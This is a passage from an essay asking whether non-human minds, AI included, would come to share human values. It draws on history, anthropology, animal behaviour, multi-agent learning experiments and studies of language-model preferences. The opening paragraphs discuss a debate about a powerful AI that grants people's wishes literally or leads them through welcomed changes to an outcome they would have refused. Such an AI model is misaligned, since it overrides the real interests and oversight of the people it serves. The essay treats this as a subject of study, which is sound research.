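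Soares accepts that a mind that gave people even a trillionth of its concern, in just the right way, might well give them a good future, but he doubts that it would care in the right way. It might grant people's wishes literally and let them ruin themselves, or be unsure whether respecting a baby's wishes meant letting the baby grow up. Christiano replies that a kind helper would change course if the people it helped objected, but this covers only the harms that people can see coming. Soares worries more about a series of changes that people welcome one by one, but that ends somewhere they would have refused to go.

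Christiano found one objection to his view compelling. Evolution shaped human feelings while our ancestors weren't clever enough to see every case where kindness put them at a disadvantage, but developers keep training an AI as it gets cleverer. Kindness would eventually disappear with enough training in situations where it was a serious handicap. He replied that AI systems mostly train in situations where being kind to people is an advantage. His reply holds for the training itself, but an AI that was kind only because it benefited would pass the same training.

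### How people have treated the weak

People have often been in the strong agent's position. In 416 BC Athens demanded the surrender of Melos, a small island that had tried to stay neutral in its war with Sparta. According to the historian Thucydides, the Melians warned that Athens might need mercy itself one day, that other neutral cities would turn against it, and that Sparta would come to help them. The Athenians replied that justice applies only between equals. Sparta didn't come, and the Athenians took the city, killed the men and enslaved the women and children.

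The Melians' warning didn't save them, but it was accurate. Twelve years later Athens lost the war, and Corinth and Thebes wanted it destroyed. Sparta refused, citing what Athens had done for Greece against the Persians. Sparta may also have wanted a counterweight to Thebes, so its mercy is weak evidence of concern for Athens.

The treatment of the Cherokee is a clearer case, because the balance of power changed while the people stayed much the same. While European empires and the young United States competed for eastern North America, Native nations could trade with one power and threaten to side with another. After 1815 they had no rival to turn to. Congress passed the Indian Removal Act in 1830, and in 1838 soldiers began forcing the Cherokee west. About 4,000 of the roughly 16,000 Cherokee died. This fits the prediction from the worked example. However, concern for the weak nearly outweighed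 the value of the land. Many Americans with nothing to fear from the Cherokee petitioned against the Act, and the House of Representatives passed it by only 102 votes to 97.

Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade is better evidence that the strong can care about the weak for their own sake. Parliament banned British ships from the trade in 1807, while it was still profitable, and the navy then spent decades intercepting other countries' slave ships. Well over a thousand sailors died, mostly of disease. The captives could not reward or punish Britain. Historians disagree about how far economic interests also favoured abolition.

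Animals are a stricter test, since they can't bargain, form alliances or take revenge. People kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, many of them after short lives in close confinement. Hatcheries kill billions of male chicks on their first day because the chicks will never lay eggs and aren't worth fattening. But many countries punish cruelty to animals, and Christiano's estimate that people would give weaker creatures over a millionth of their resources seems right. A millionth of the world's yearly output is a little over $100 million, and one British charity, the RSPCA, spends more than that.

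Most of this kindness goes to species that people find appealing, and they tend to abandon it when it becomes expensive. It also comes from mammals with inherited feelings for the young and helpless, so we can't use it to estimate how often a mind without those feelings would be kind. But the animals don't have to become stronger to receive it. Germany banned the killing of male chicks from 2022, at a cost of a few cents an egg, although the chicks had no more power than before.

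## What other animals and human societies show

The Athenians at Melos, the Americans who petitioned against removing the Cherokee and the Germans who banned the killing of male chicks were all human, so we can't tell from their behaviour whether a different kind of mind would share their mercy or their ruthlessness. Other animals provide better evidence. Comparisons between human societies also help, though less than they seem to.

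### How to count independent cases

A habit that species inherited from a common ancestor, such as nursing in mammals, counts as one case no matter how many species have it. Flight counts as four cases because insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats evolved it separately. Similarly, if two species share a value that their last common ancestor lacked, something about their ways of life probably led both to it.

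Social animals that don't punish cheats also count as evidence, so a list of those that do should include them for comparison. A trait can also be partly new and partly inherited. Octopuses and people evolved camera-like eyes separately, but both grow them with the help of related genes that their common ancestor already had.

By this standard, all human societies count as a single case, because people everywhere have the same distant ancestors and neighbouring societies have copied one another for thousands of years. A value found in every society would probably be more than a local custom, but it could still depend on human bodies or instincts.

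### Seven kinds of cooperation

The largest surveys of moral values test morality-as-cooperation, the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to the problems of living together. The theory predicts that people everywhere will approve of helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods and respecting other people's property.

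Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse checked this in *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), using a standard sample of 60 societies from an archive of anthropologists' writings. Each society had at least 1,200 pages of material, and at least one trained anthropologist had lived there for more than a year. The researchers read 3,460 paragraphs, looking for signs that people thought any of the seven behaviours good or bad. They found 962 such judgements, and all but one were favourable. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who could admire open theft because it showed that the thief wasn't afraid of the owner. Seven other paragraphs reported that the Chuuk approved of respecting property.

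The coding rules make this result less impressive than it looks, since they counted even the mere phrase "property rights" as approval. The theory can also accommodate exceptions, because it allows that people may condemn one kind of cooperation when it interferes with a larger one, as when thieves loyally help each other rob a bank. The psychologist Paul Bloom, in a comment published with Curry and colleagues' work, was unsure what would count against the theory. He added that people also moralise matters that have little to do with cooperation, such as sex and the treatment of corpses.

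The evidence is much stronger for some values than for others. The researchers found approval of respecting property in 54 societies but approval of dividing disputed goods in only nine. The low figure partly reflects a strict definition, since they left out general praise for sharing, which was common. Still, nine societies can't rule out much. If a fraction q of all societies disapproved of a behaviour, the chance of finding no disapproval in n independent societies would be

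(1 − q)ⁿ

If a quarter of societies disapproved, a random sample of nine would include none of them about 8% of the time, and one of 54 would include none less than once in a million times.

The formula assumes that the societies are independent, and they aren't. If ten of them learned their rule against theft from the same missionaries, they would amount to one case. The sample covers six regions to reduce this problem, but Curry and colleagues accept that the problem remains. *Gods are watching and so what?*, a study of religion in 15 cultures, lists other weaknesses of such databases: systematic gaps in the data, unrepresentative samples and outdated coding schemes.

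In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) extended the survey to 256 societies, including the original 60, by having a computer count words from a dictionary they built for each value, with entries such as "clan" for family and "split the difference" for fairness. Most of the values again appeared in most societies, with only small differences between regions or between herders, farmers and hunter-gatherers. The table gives the percentage of societies in which each method found each value.

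| Value | Human readers, 60 societies | Word counts, same 60 | Word counts, 196 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 78 | 88 | 78 |
| Group loyalty | 73 | 95 | 88 |
| Reciprocity | 72 | 88 | 69 |
| Bravery (the word counts also include generosity) | 53 | 92 | 78 |
| Deference | 58 | 92 | 81 |
| Fairness | 15 | 58 | 43 |
| Property | 90 | 85 | 76 |

Counting words overstates how often the texts discuss a value. Of the paragraphs that people had also read, the computer flagged 579 as being about family values. The readers had found those values in only 138, including 110 of those the computer flagged. The method also gives the same score to a sentence that calls helping one's family good and one that calls it bad. So the study is good evidence that the other 196 societies talk about the same subjects, but weaker evidence that they hold the same views.

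Alfano and colleagues looked at some of the paragraphs themselves and found apparent exceptions. The !Kung San of southern Africa place no value on fighting, and their heroes are healers. Bedouin in Arabia took pride in stealing an enemy's cattle. Pashtun adults in one study encouraged children to steal from other houses and from each other. The researchers see the thefts as conflicts between values, in which courage outweighs property. The Bedouin case also suggests that the rule many societies share is narrower than "don't steal" and mainly protects the people one has to live with. Game theory would predict this narrower rule, since stealing from an enemy doesn't risk losing a trading partner.

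### What people offer a stranger

People who praise the same things may still behave differently. *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005) compared behaviour directly by having 564 pairs of people in 15 small-scale societies play the ultimatum game. A proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money, here worth at least a day's wages, between themselves and a responder. If the responder accepts, they divide it that way. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. Each pair played once, anonymously. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, so a proposer who cared only about money and expected this would offer as little as possible.

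Proposers in all 15 societies generally offered more than that, but how much more varied widely. Offers by students in industrial countries usually average 40 to 45%. The average was about 25% among the Quichua of Ecuador and the Machiguenga of Peru, and 57% in Lamalera, a whale-hunting village in Indonesia. Different methods could explain some of the variation, since the Lamalerans divided cigarettes instead of money. But when the same researcher used the same procedure with the Machiguenga and with students in Los Angeles, the averages were still 26% and 48%.

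Responders also differed. The Tsimane of Bolivia accepted all 70 offers, although nearly half were for 30% or less. The Hadza of Tanzania refused 9 of the 21 offers of 20% or less. In New Guinea, the Au and Gnau refused offers of more than half nearly as often as offers of less than half. The Tsimane and Gnau results are hard to reconcile with the theory that people everywhere object to getting less than an equal share.

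Offers tended to be higher in societies where people traded more in markets and where making a living required cooperation outside the family. Lamalerans need large crews to catch a whale, while Machiguenga families can mostly support themselves. This fits the idea that people learn fairness where it benefits them. But offers also varied widely within each society, and differences between societies explained only about 12% of the variation in individual offers.

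Fear of refusal doesn't fully explain the offers. In a version of the game where the other player couldn't refuse, the Tsimane still gave away 32% on average, the Orma of Kenya 31% and the Hadza 20%. This is some evidence that these players value giving for its own sake. Their giving may also be a habit from daily life, where gifts are seldom anonymous and givers can expect something back.

Markets may also affect how widely people extend their concern. Enke's *Market exposure and human morality* analysed the folklore of 943 pre-industrial groups and found that stories from groups with money and trade between communities gave more prominence to trust, guilt and universalist values, which apply the same moral standards to outsiders as to neighbours. If trade helped cause this, Christianity was not the only route to concern for distant people. Causation could also run the other way, since people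 who trust outsiders find it easier to trade with them.

### Shipwrecked groups

None of these societies started from nothing. Zarncke claimed that people would pick up the principles of the four-step account even without an existing society, and that this happens in some randomly assembled societies. Shipwrecks come fairly close to a test of this claim, because survivors who didn't choose each other's company have to organise a new life together.

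In Quillette's *So This Is the (Real) Tale of Our Castaways* (2019), the sociologist Nicholas Christakis describes 20 groups of shipwreck survivors from between 1500 and 1900. Each group had at least 19 people who were stranded for at least two months. The groups that did best usually had friendships, cooperation and leaders who weren't brutal. When the *Julia Ann* hit a Pacific reef in 1855, the captain told an officer to leave behind $8,000 of the captain's money and carry a girl ashore. Two months later, the captain and nine others rowed 217 miles to get help, and all 51 castaways survived.

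Other groups turned violent. Survivors of the *Batavia* planned the mass murder of women and children in 1629 to make supplies last longer. On Inaccessible Island in 1821, the crew of the *Blenden Hall* attacked the passengers, and three rival groups built separate boats. Violence wasn't typical of the 20 camps, but groups that destroyed themselves within two months would not be in the sample.

It is also hard to tell whether cooperation kept people alive or good conditions made it easier to cooperate. In 1864, two ships ran aground at opposite ends of Auckland Island, south of New Zealand. According to Te Ara, New Zealand's official encyclopedia, all five men from the *Grafton* survived, while only three of the 19 who got ashore from the *Invercauld* lived to leave the island. The blog Darwinian Conservatism (2021) reports Christakis's explanation that the *Grafton*'s men organised themselves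 into a good society and the others didn't. But The Generalist Academy's *Twin shipwrecks* (2021) points out that the *Grafton*'s men also had tools, weapons, two months of supplies and a seal colony nearby. The *Invercauld*'s crew had almost nothing, and accidentally burned all their matches while trying to dry them.

The more basic problem is that every castaway had already grown up in a society. Most were men used to the ranks and discipline of a ship. Half of those from the *Julia Ann* were Mormons, whom the captain found easy to govern. The *Blenden Hall*'s castaways divided partly by class, rank, sex and race, all distinctions they had brought with them. These people may have been relying on what they already knew about living together rather than working it out for themselves.

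Even if the castaways had discovered it, they may not have learned it from reward. The Pennsylvania Gazette reports that Christakis expects eight features in every society, including friendship, cooperation, mild hierarchy and a preference for one's own group, and traces them to our genes. The castaways are therefore weak evidence for the four-step account over Byrnes's view. Only studying people who had never belonged to a society could separate learning from memory, but no infant survives without other people.

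In 1797, 17 survivors of the *Sydney Cove* shipwreck landed on the south-eastern coast of Australia and set out to walk nearly 400 miles to Port Jackson. Aboriginal people several times fed them, guided them and took them across rivers, though others wounded three of them. The ancestors of the two groups had been apart for about 50,000 years, so recent cultural borrowing can't explain why both knew what it meant to help a stranger across a river, but a shared human nature can.

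### Helping in rats and birds

In 2011 Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal, Jean Decety and Peggy Mason put rats in an arena with a cagemate trapped in a narrow tube. Over 12 days, 23 of the 30 rats learned to open the tube. Only 5 of 40 did so when the tube was empty or held a toy. When there was a second tube full of chocolate, rats usually opened both and often left some chocolate for their companion.

The rats may have wanted company more than they wanted to help. In a 2014 experiment by Alan Silberberg and colleagues, rats were less likely to open the tube if the trapped rat came out into a separate compartment. This is a serious objection, although some rats in the original study kept freeing companions they couldn't join.

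Bartal's group then tested which rats would get help. White rats freed white strangers, but freed black-hooded strangers only if they had once lived with a black-hooded rat. White rats raised from birth among black-hooded rats helped black-hooded strangers and ignored white ones. Rats must therefore learn who counts as one of their own. The experiment doesn't show whether they also learn to care, because an inborn drive to help could respond to whichever type of rat had become familiar.

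Rats and people are both mammals, so their similarity may be inherited. Birds make a better comparison, since their last common ancestor with mammals lived over 300 million years ago and probably had a simple social life. In 2020 Désirée Brucks and Auguste von Bayern taught African grey parrots to exchange tokens for nuts. When only the neighbouring bird could make the exchange, seven of eight parrots passed it tokens, although they got nothing in return at the time. Blue-headed macaws, which are also social parrots, hardly ever did. Orlaith Fraser and Thomas Bugnyar reported in 2010 that young ravens tended to sit with or preen a companion that had just lost a fight, especially if the two had a close relationship.

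If these birds' motives resemble ours, concern for companions has evolved at least twice. Most birds and mammals spend weeks or years looking after their young, which fits the idea that concern for others began as parental care. But the macaws show that living in groups and caring for young aren't enough to make an animal help its neighbours.

### Unequal pay

The claim that other animals object to unfairness is more doubtful than it seemed 20 years ago. *Social and Non-social Mechanisms of Inequity Aversion in Non-human Animals* describes a well-known 2003 experiment in which Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal had capuchin monkeys trade tokens for pieces of cucumber. Capuchins much prefer grapes, and when a neighbour got one for the same task, some monkeys refused the cucumber or stopped trading. Researchers later reported similar reactions in macaques, chimpanzees, dogs and other species.

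A monkey that refuses a piece of cucumber after seeing its neighbour get a grape may object to getting less, or it may have expected a grape once it saw one. If it expected a grape, it should be just as likely to refuse the cucumber when the experimenter puts the grape in an empty cage. Ritov, Völter and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals*, combined the data from 23 studies of 18 species in which animals could accept or refuse unequal rewards. They found no evidence that animals object to getting less than a partner. This result outweighs the individual positive reports, though a different kind of test might still find such evidence.

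Even a clear refusal by an animal would be weaker evidence of an aversion to inequality than a refusal in the ultimatum game. The review *Inequity aversion in dogs* notes that a person who refuses a bad offer in that game leaves both players with nothing, and therefore equal. A monkey that throws away its cucumber makes the inequality worse, because its neighbour still gets the grape.

Some researchers thought that a dislike of unequal rewards evolved in cooperative species as protection against partners who take too much. Heaney, Gray and Taylor (2017), in *Kea show no evidence of inequity aversion*, tested kea, New Zealand parrots that live in groups but aren't known to cooperate in the wild. The birds didn't mind when a partner got better food or did less work. This seemed to support the theory at the time, but it isn't evidence about cooperation if cooperative species don't mind either.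 Demanding equal shares may be a uniquely human trait, and even among humans, the Tsimane accepted very low offers.

### Reputation among fish

Cleaner wrasse, small fish of the Indian and Pacific Oceans, are a much clearer case of convergence. They eat parasites off larger "client" fish that visit them, but they prefer the clients' protective mucus. When a cleaner cheats by biting off mucus, the client visibly jolts.

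Redouan Bshary and colleagues have found that client fish respond to cleaner fish much as game theory would predict. After a cleaner bites them, clients that can reach several cleaners go to a different one, while those with only one nearby chase the cleaner that bit them. Waiting clients also watch how a cleaner treats its current client and prefer cleaners that behave well, and cleaners cheat less when other fish are watching. When a male and female clean together and the female bites a model client, causing both to lose their meal, the male chases her and she behaves better afterwards.

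People and cleaner wrasse last shared an ancestor more than 400 million years ago, and that ancestor presumably did not provide services to other animals. Choosing partners, punishing cheats and protecting a reputation therefore arose separately in two very different animals that faced a similar problem. Nobody has found that a cleaner cares about the welfare of the fish it cleans, and its behaviour gives no reason to think so. It treats them well while they can leave, hit back or alert other fish by jolting.

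Ravens also keep track of cheats. In a 2015 experiment, two ravens had to pull opposite ends of a string at the same time to bring in food. When one took both shares, the other became less willing to cooperate with it.

### Insect colonies

*Alien Axiology* puts ants, bees and humans on the same path towards greater cooperation. Large colonies with workers that rarely or never breed have evolved several times, in ants, bees, wasps, termites and a mammal, the naked mole-rat. But insect colonies show that animals can cooperate on a huge scale without friendship or reputation. Relatedness explains much of this cooperation, as Hamilton's rule predicts.

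Ants recognise nestmates mainly by a shared smell and usually don't know them as individuals. In the 1950s, E. O. Wilson and colleagues put oleic acid, a chemical that dead ants give off, on live ants. This one chemical was enough for other workers to treat the live ants as dead, even though they were kicking. The workers carried them to the refuse heap and kept taking them back until the live ants had cleaned themselves.

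Some ants do things that look like kindness. Matabele ants in Africa raid termite nests and carry injured nestmates home, where others lick their wounds. Erik Frank and colleagues reported in 2018 that about 80% of injured ants died within a day without treatment, compared with about 10% of those treated. The colony gets back a worker that will soon fight again, and ants that have lost most of their legs usually get no help. An alien that had evolved from such insects might find it strange to nurse the dying.

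Honeybees enforce rules as well. Workers can lay unfertilised eggs, but other workers eat nearly all of them. This resembles punishing a cheat, though if bees could reason, as Darwin imagined, they would presumably call it a duty. So cooperation, care of the injured and enforcement have all evolved independently in different species, but the motives behind them may have little in common with ours.

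### Octopuses

Octopuses are a test of whether learning well is enough for an animal to come to share human values. Their last common ancestor with humans lived more than 500 million years ago and was probably something like a small worm. They have about 500 million neurons, most of them in their arms, and can learn to open jars and find their way through mazes. *Alien Axiology* predicts that highly intelligent aliens will usually be humanoid and cooperative, but octopuses, the most intelligent animals so distantly related to us, have eight arms and mostly live alone.

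Octopuses can tell individuals apart. In a 2010 experiment by Roland Anderson and colleagues, one person regularly fed some giant Pacific octopuses and another touched them with a bristly stick. Within two weeks the octopuses responded differently to the two people, even though both wore the same uniform. An octopus can therefore learn who treats it well, as the third step of the four-step account requires. But it seldom needs others, because it finds its own food from the time it hatches, and another octopus may try to eat it.

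Octopuses manage their partners when they can gain from company. Eduardo Sampaio and colleagues filmed octopuses hunting with reef fish. The fish search for prey, the octopus drives it out of crevices, and the octopus occasionally punches a fish. In a 2024 study, octopuses mostly punched fish that contributed little to the hunt. This looks like convergence on punishment as a means, but there is no sign that octopuses value the fish's company for its own sake.

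In 2018 Eric Edsinger and Gül Dölen gave octopuses MDMA, the drug ecstasy, which makes people feel warmly towards others. They put each animal in a tank with three connected chambers. One chamber held a male octopus under a pot, and another held a toy. Sober octopuses tended to avoid the male, but after a bath in the drug they spent more time near him and touched his pot more freely. MDMA acts on a protein that transports serotonin, a chemical messenger, and the researchers found that the protein's binding site for the drug is nearly the same in octopuses and people.

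Only four octopuses took part in the main drug comparison. Each was tested sober first and on the drug later, so they may also have grown used to the male. If the effect is real, the chemistry behind it is old, like the genes for eyes, even though human sociability is not. This suggests that a solitary animal may have some of the machinery for enjoying company but keep it switched off most of the time, perhaps until mating.

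Octopuses show that intelligence and learning don't always lead to friendship. They don't help to choose between the four-step account and Byrnes's theory, because an octopus lacks the circumstances that the four-step account requires and, apparently, the drives that Byrnes's theory requires. Researchers could test the two by raising young octopuses that got all their food through the same companion. If the octopuses kept seeking that companion long after the food had stopped, that would be the best evidence so far from an animal for the four-step account.

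### Which values follow which history

Choosing reliable partners and punishing cheats depend on repeated dealings with others who can leave or retaliate. A species' ancestry matters little, and even a mostly solitary octopus does something similar when it hunts in a group. Concern for reputation also requires an audience, which cleaner wrasse and people have. Colonies of close relatives can cooperate without such concern.

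Shared descent better explains why some animals comfort and rescue companions, but "mammalian" is too narrow a label, given the parrots and ravens. The behaviour seems to occur mainly in animals whose ancestors cared for their young, though not in all of them. The macaws live in groups, as the other parrots do, so group living alone can't explain why the macaws didn't help.

Human groups generally approve of loyalty, reciprocity and respect for property, but they vary in whom these rules protect, how much they value courage and what share they think a stranger deserves. Fairness is the hardest value to classify as shared or variable. Turn-taking seemed likely to result from repeated dealings, but other animals show no clear objection to unequal rewards, and the survey of 60 societies has direct evidence about fair division from only nine.

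## What artificial agents show

Researchers can choose an artificial agent's reward, its companions and everything it learns from, whereas they can't choose what an octopus finds rewarding. Artificial agents could provide the independent cases that human societies can't, but only if they didn't get their values from people.

Some artificial agents learn only by acting in a simulated world, starting from random behaviour. Language models learn first from an enormous amount of human writing, and then from further training that rewards the answers their makers want. Suppose someone thinks it as likely as not that any learner would come to approve of honesty, and then finds that two artificial systems both approve of it. If both learned from human writing, they would probably both approve anyway. Say the chance is 0.99 if the wider claim is true and 0.95 if it's false. The finding should then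 raise confidence in the claim from 50% to

0.99/(0.99 + 0.95) ≈ 51%

If neither system had ever met anything human, the chance that both would approve might be only 0.1 if the claim were false. Confidence should then rise to

0.99/(0.99 + 0.1) ≈ 91%

Language models belong to the human case by the standard used earlier for counting independent cases, however many companies build them. Agents trained from scratch could be much better evidence, but they are far less capable, and their designers still choose the game and the reward. If a designer adds a reward for helping others and the agents then help, they have only learned to do what the designer rewarded.

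### Larger networks and useless rules

In an early experiment with agents trained from scratch, greater capacity made them more cooperative in one game and less cooperative in another. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained pairs of agents to maximize only their own points. In Gathering, the agents collected apples and could fire a beam at each other, and two hits removed the rival for a while. Hits earned no points, so the only reason to fire was to have the apples to oneself. Agents fired often when apples were scarce and rarely when they were plentiful. In Wolfpack, two wolves chased a prey animal, and both earned more if they were close together when one caught it.

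Agents with larger neural networks fired at rivals more often in Gathering but hunted together more in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues explain that hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, and hunting with a partner is harder to learn than hunting alone. A larger network helped the agents master the harder behaviour, whether it was friendly or hostile. This counts equally against the claim in *Alien Axiology* that intelligence brings cooperation and against the opposite claim.

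Patience made the agents less cooperative in both games. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, patience encourages cooperation, because cheating brings an immediate gain but a later loss. In Gathering, an attacker has to spend time aiming before it gets the extra apples, so an agent that cares more about the future has more reason to attack.

Another early experiment showed that a pointless rule can help a group to enforce a useful one. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, had agents forage for coloured berries worth 4 points each. One colour was poisonous, but the poison took effect only 100 steps later, when it cut the value of every further berry to 1. An agent could hardly work out which berry had harmed it. In some groups, anyone who ate the poisonous berry changed colour in the eyes of the others. An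 agent that zapped a marked offender gained 15 points, while zapping an innocent agent cost 20. If a fraction h of an agent's hits landed on offenders, its average gain per hit was

15h − 20(1 − h) = 35h − 20

Punishing was therefore worthwhile only for an agent that picked out real offenders more than 57% of the time. A beginner may well do worse than that and stop punishing. When the researchers added a second taboo, on a harmless berry, the agents had more offenders to practise on. The agents learned to punish and obey faster and more reliably, and in the middle of training their groups did better than groups with the useful taboo alone.

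These agents did not care about one another's welfare or about rules for their own sake. But the researchers supplied the taboos, the marks and the reward for punishing. The experiment explains how rules such as the heavy-hat norm might be useful, but leaves open whether selfish agents would invent rules or enforce them at a loss to themselves.

### Cooperation from self-interest alone

Several results from 2026 go further, because selfish agents learned to cooperate without any added reward for it. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, each learner played half its matches against another learner and half against simple fixed strategies drawn at random, and had to work out from the play which it was facing. These learners came to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. When the researchers left out the fixed strategies, or told the learners whom they were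 playing, the learners ended up defecting against each other.

The researchers tested in stages whether mutual pressure explained the cooperation. They first trained a new agent against a frozen copy of an adaptable one, and the new agent learned to draw the copy into cooperating on unfair terms. They then set two of these exploiters against each other. Each tried to push the other into cooperating, and both ended up doing so. Because the cooperation arose from self-interested attempts at extortion, it is evidence that agents converge on means but gives no sign that they share an end.

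Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, found that a population of selfish learners can reach cooperation if some of them learn slowly. Each agent's strategy consists of two probabilities, p for cooperating after its partner cooperated and q for cooperating after its partner defected. The difference r = p − q measures how strongly the agent responds to its partner. Cooperating more often costs an agent c for each extra time, and its partner responds by cooperating r times more, which is worth b each time. The gain is therefore

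br − c

and cooperation pays only against partners whose r is greater than c/b. In the main simulation c/b was a half.

The 2,500 agents kept adjusting their strategies in whatever direction raised their own average payoff fastest. When they learned at the same speed, they ended up always defecting. When their speeds varied widely around the same average, they ended up always returning cooperation and forgiving about half of all defections. Both populations began by becoming unforgiving, with q close to 0. But the slow learners in the varied population still had much of their original readiness to return cooperation, p. Because their p was still high and their q was near 0, their r was high, and everyone else began to gain by cooperating with them.

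The folk theorem allows both cooperation and defection, so it doesn't predict which will occur. The selfish pairs that McAvoy and colleagues simulated mostly ended in defection, unlike Wolfe and Plotkin's agents, which suggests that a varied population can reach cooperation when a pair of learners doesn't. But those agents could choose only two numbers, and although their cooperation recovered from disturbances, it wasn't tested against the endless supply of new strategies that García and van Veelen think will eventually undo any equilibrium.

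Reputation is harder to learn than direct exchange, because the reward for a good deed comes from strangers. In *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026), Lin, Poupart and colleagues put one selfish learner into a population whose members already followed Standing or Stern Judging, two of the reputation rules described earlier. Standard learning methods failed, producing agents that acted the same way whatever their partner's reputation. In the researchers' method, the agent builds a model of how others react and uses it to work out how each act will affect their opinions and, through them, its own future reward. With this method, the learner worked out whom to help and what to report about others, and reached 99% of the score for full cooperation.

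That is a good demonstration that a newcomer can learn a community's moral rules purely for gain, but it doesn't explain where the rules came from. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work in which learners with public reputations never learned to cooperate unless the researchers added an extra bonus or agents with fixed strategies. The agents in *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* are a counterexample.

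### Cooperation that designers put into the reward

In other games, selfish learners fail, and researchers get cooperation by adding a social term to the reward, which depends on how others are doing. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) used a game in which five agents are shut in a room. The door opens if at least three pull a lever at once, which costs each of them 1, and everyone standing at the open door earns 10. The group does best when three agents pull and two stand at the door, for a total of 2 × 10 − 3 = 17. Selfish learners earned nothing, because pulling the lever benefits only other agents.

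The researchers then had each agent learn to predict its own rewards and apply the prediction to what it saw the others do. An agent that had once got out of the door could tell that another agent at the open door was doing well. Finally, they made each agent's learning depend partly on these estimates. Suppose two agents are pulling and two are waiting at the door. A third pull costs the agent 1 and brings the others 20. If the agent gives each of the others' rewards a weight of w, pulling is worth

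20w − 1

so any weight above 0.05 is enough. In the best versions the groups reached 17.

The agents learned to estimate how others were doing, but the researchers made them care about those estimates, as an inborn circuit does in Byrnes's theory. The experiment doesn't test Millidge's idea that caring would arise by itself, because the selfish agents had no model of anyone's rewards to apply to others.

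The choice of social term also affected which norm emerged. In a game called Clean Up, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, and cleaning earns nothing. Agents rewarded for the others' success produced the most apples, but the two poorest of the five did 96% of the cleaning, and the poorest earned nothing. Agents penalized for being ahead or behind shared both the apples and the cleaning almost equally, and produced about 12% fewer apples. The first group could also be seen as benevolent, and nothing in the game made either arrangement the moral one. The researchers in effect chose between them when they wrote the reward.

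Other recent work adds different social terms to the reward. In *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ren, Li and Yao (2025) let agents judge their neighbours and adjusted each agent's reward according to its resulting reputation. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) proposes adding other agents' payoffs to an agent's own in proportion to genetic relatedness, which amounts to writing Hamilton's rule into the reward.

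The failures of selfish learners are weaker evidence for Byrnes's view than they look. In the room with the lever, an episode lasts at most five steps and nobody can repay a favour, so game theory would predict failure too. Clean Up is a better test because the same agents spend 1,000 steps together. Selfish learners rarely cleaned there either, but they may have failed only because they learned poorly. Lin and colleagues' results show that a better learning method can find benefits that standard methods miss.

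### What language models prefer

Language models are much more capable than any of these agents, and their preferences are strikingly similar. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models to choose between pairs of described outcomes and tested whether a single scale of value could account for each model's choices. The scale fit the choices of more capable models better, and these models were less likely to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. More capable models also ranked outcomes more similarly to one another.

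Coherence doesn't show which values a mind has, since a machine devoted to the digits of pi could be perfectly coherent. The growing agreement is more relevant, but the models' answers had no consequences for them. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then start on the one they had chosen. Here too, more capable models were more consistent. Nearly all the models tended to choose explaining concepts and to avoid recommending products or making ethical judgements. They also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. By the study's scoring, a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about one time in seven.

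How closely two models agree depends on what they are asked to rank. When Wang and colleagues compared how pairs of models ranked ten types of question, the correlation was typically about 0.79, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For professional tasks from different industries, it was only 0.5 to 0.6, and a few pairs hardly agreed at all.

Some of these preferences don't seem to come from anything the models' makers rewarded. The models tended to choose the shorter version of a tedious job, such as putting words in alphabetical order, although their training often rewards tedious work. But people also dislike tedium, and have written complaints about it for centuries. They also put off telling each other unwelcome truths. A model could have learned both habits from human text, even if minds in general don't tend to develop them.

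It's also unclear how far these preferences guide what models do. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, confirmed that seven models had consistent preferences. A scale fitted to some of a model's choices predicted the rest with 94% accuracy. They then told each model that if its essay, translation or other piece of work won a competition, the sponsor would fund a certain outcome. Judges who didn't know which outcome was on offer compared the results. Work done for an outcome the model had ranked highly won 51.2% of the comparisons, no better than chance. Urging the models to do well raised the figure to 77%.

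A value is something an agent steers towards across many situations, so this is a serious criticism of treating choices between described outcomes as values. But in the same experiment, when success would fund something harmful, the models' work won only about 40% of comparisons with work done for no stated cause. A reluctance to help with harm did carry over from one kind of situation to another. The researchers had picked causes that the models' makers had probably trained them to reject, so this value too probably came from people.

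In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models for numerical judgements, such as how much a person with certain tastes would pay for a flight or an apartment. No single scale of value could reproduce the answers. This shows that consistency in one kind of question needn't extend to another. It doesn't show that the models' own preferences are incoherent, because the judgements were about someone else's.

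### Why shared text matters so much

Language models from different companies may agree on values, and share the same mistakes, because they learn from much of the same writing and the companies then reward similar answers, ones that are helpful and inoffensive. A more capable model picks up more of what the writing contains, so even agreement that grows with capability could simply reflect more accurate learning of human attitudes. Heylighen's term "acquired preferences" fits attitudes learned this way.

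No other species has produced writings, so researchers cannot separate the explanations in the obvious way, by training a model on such text. They could instead remove every favourable mention of honesty from the human training text and see whether the model came to favour honesty anyway. But this would be hard to do thoroughly, because ordinary words such as "cheat" and "trustworthy" imply approval of honesty, as do the many stories that end badly for liars.

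### Groups of language models

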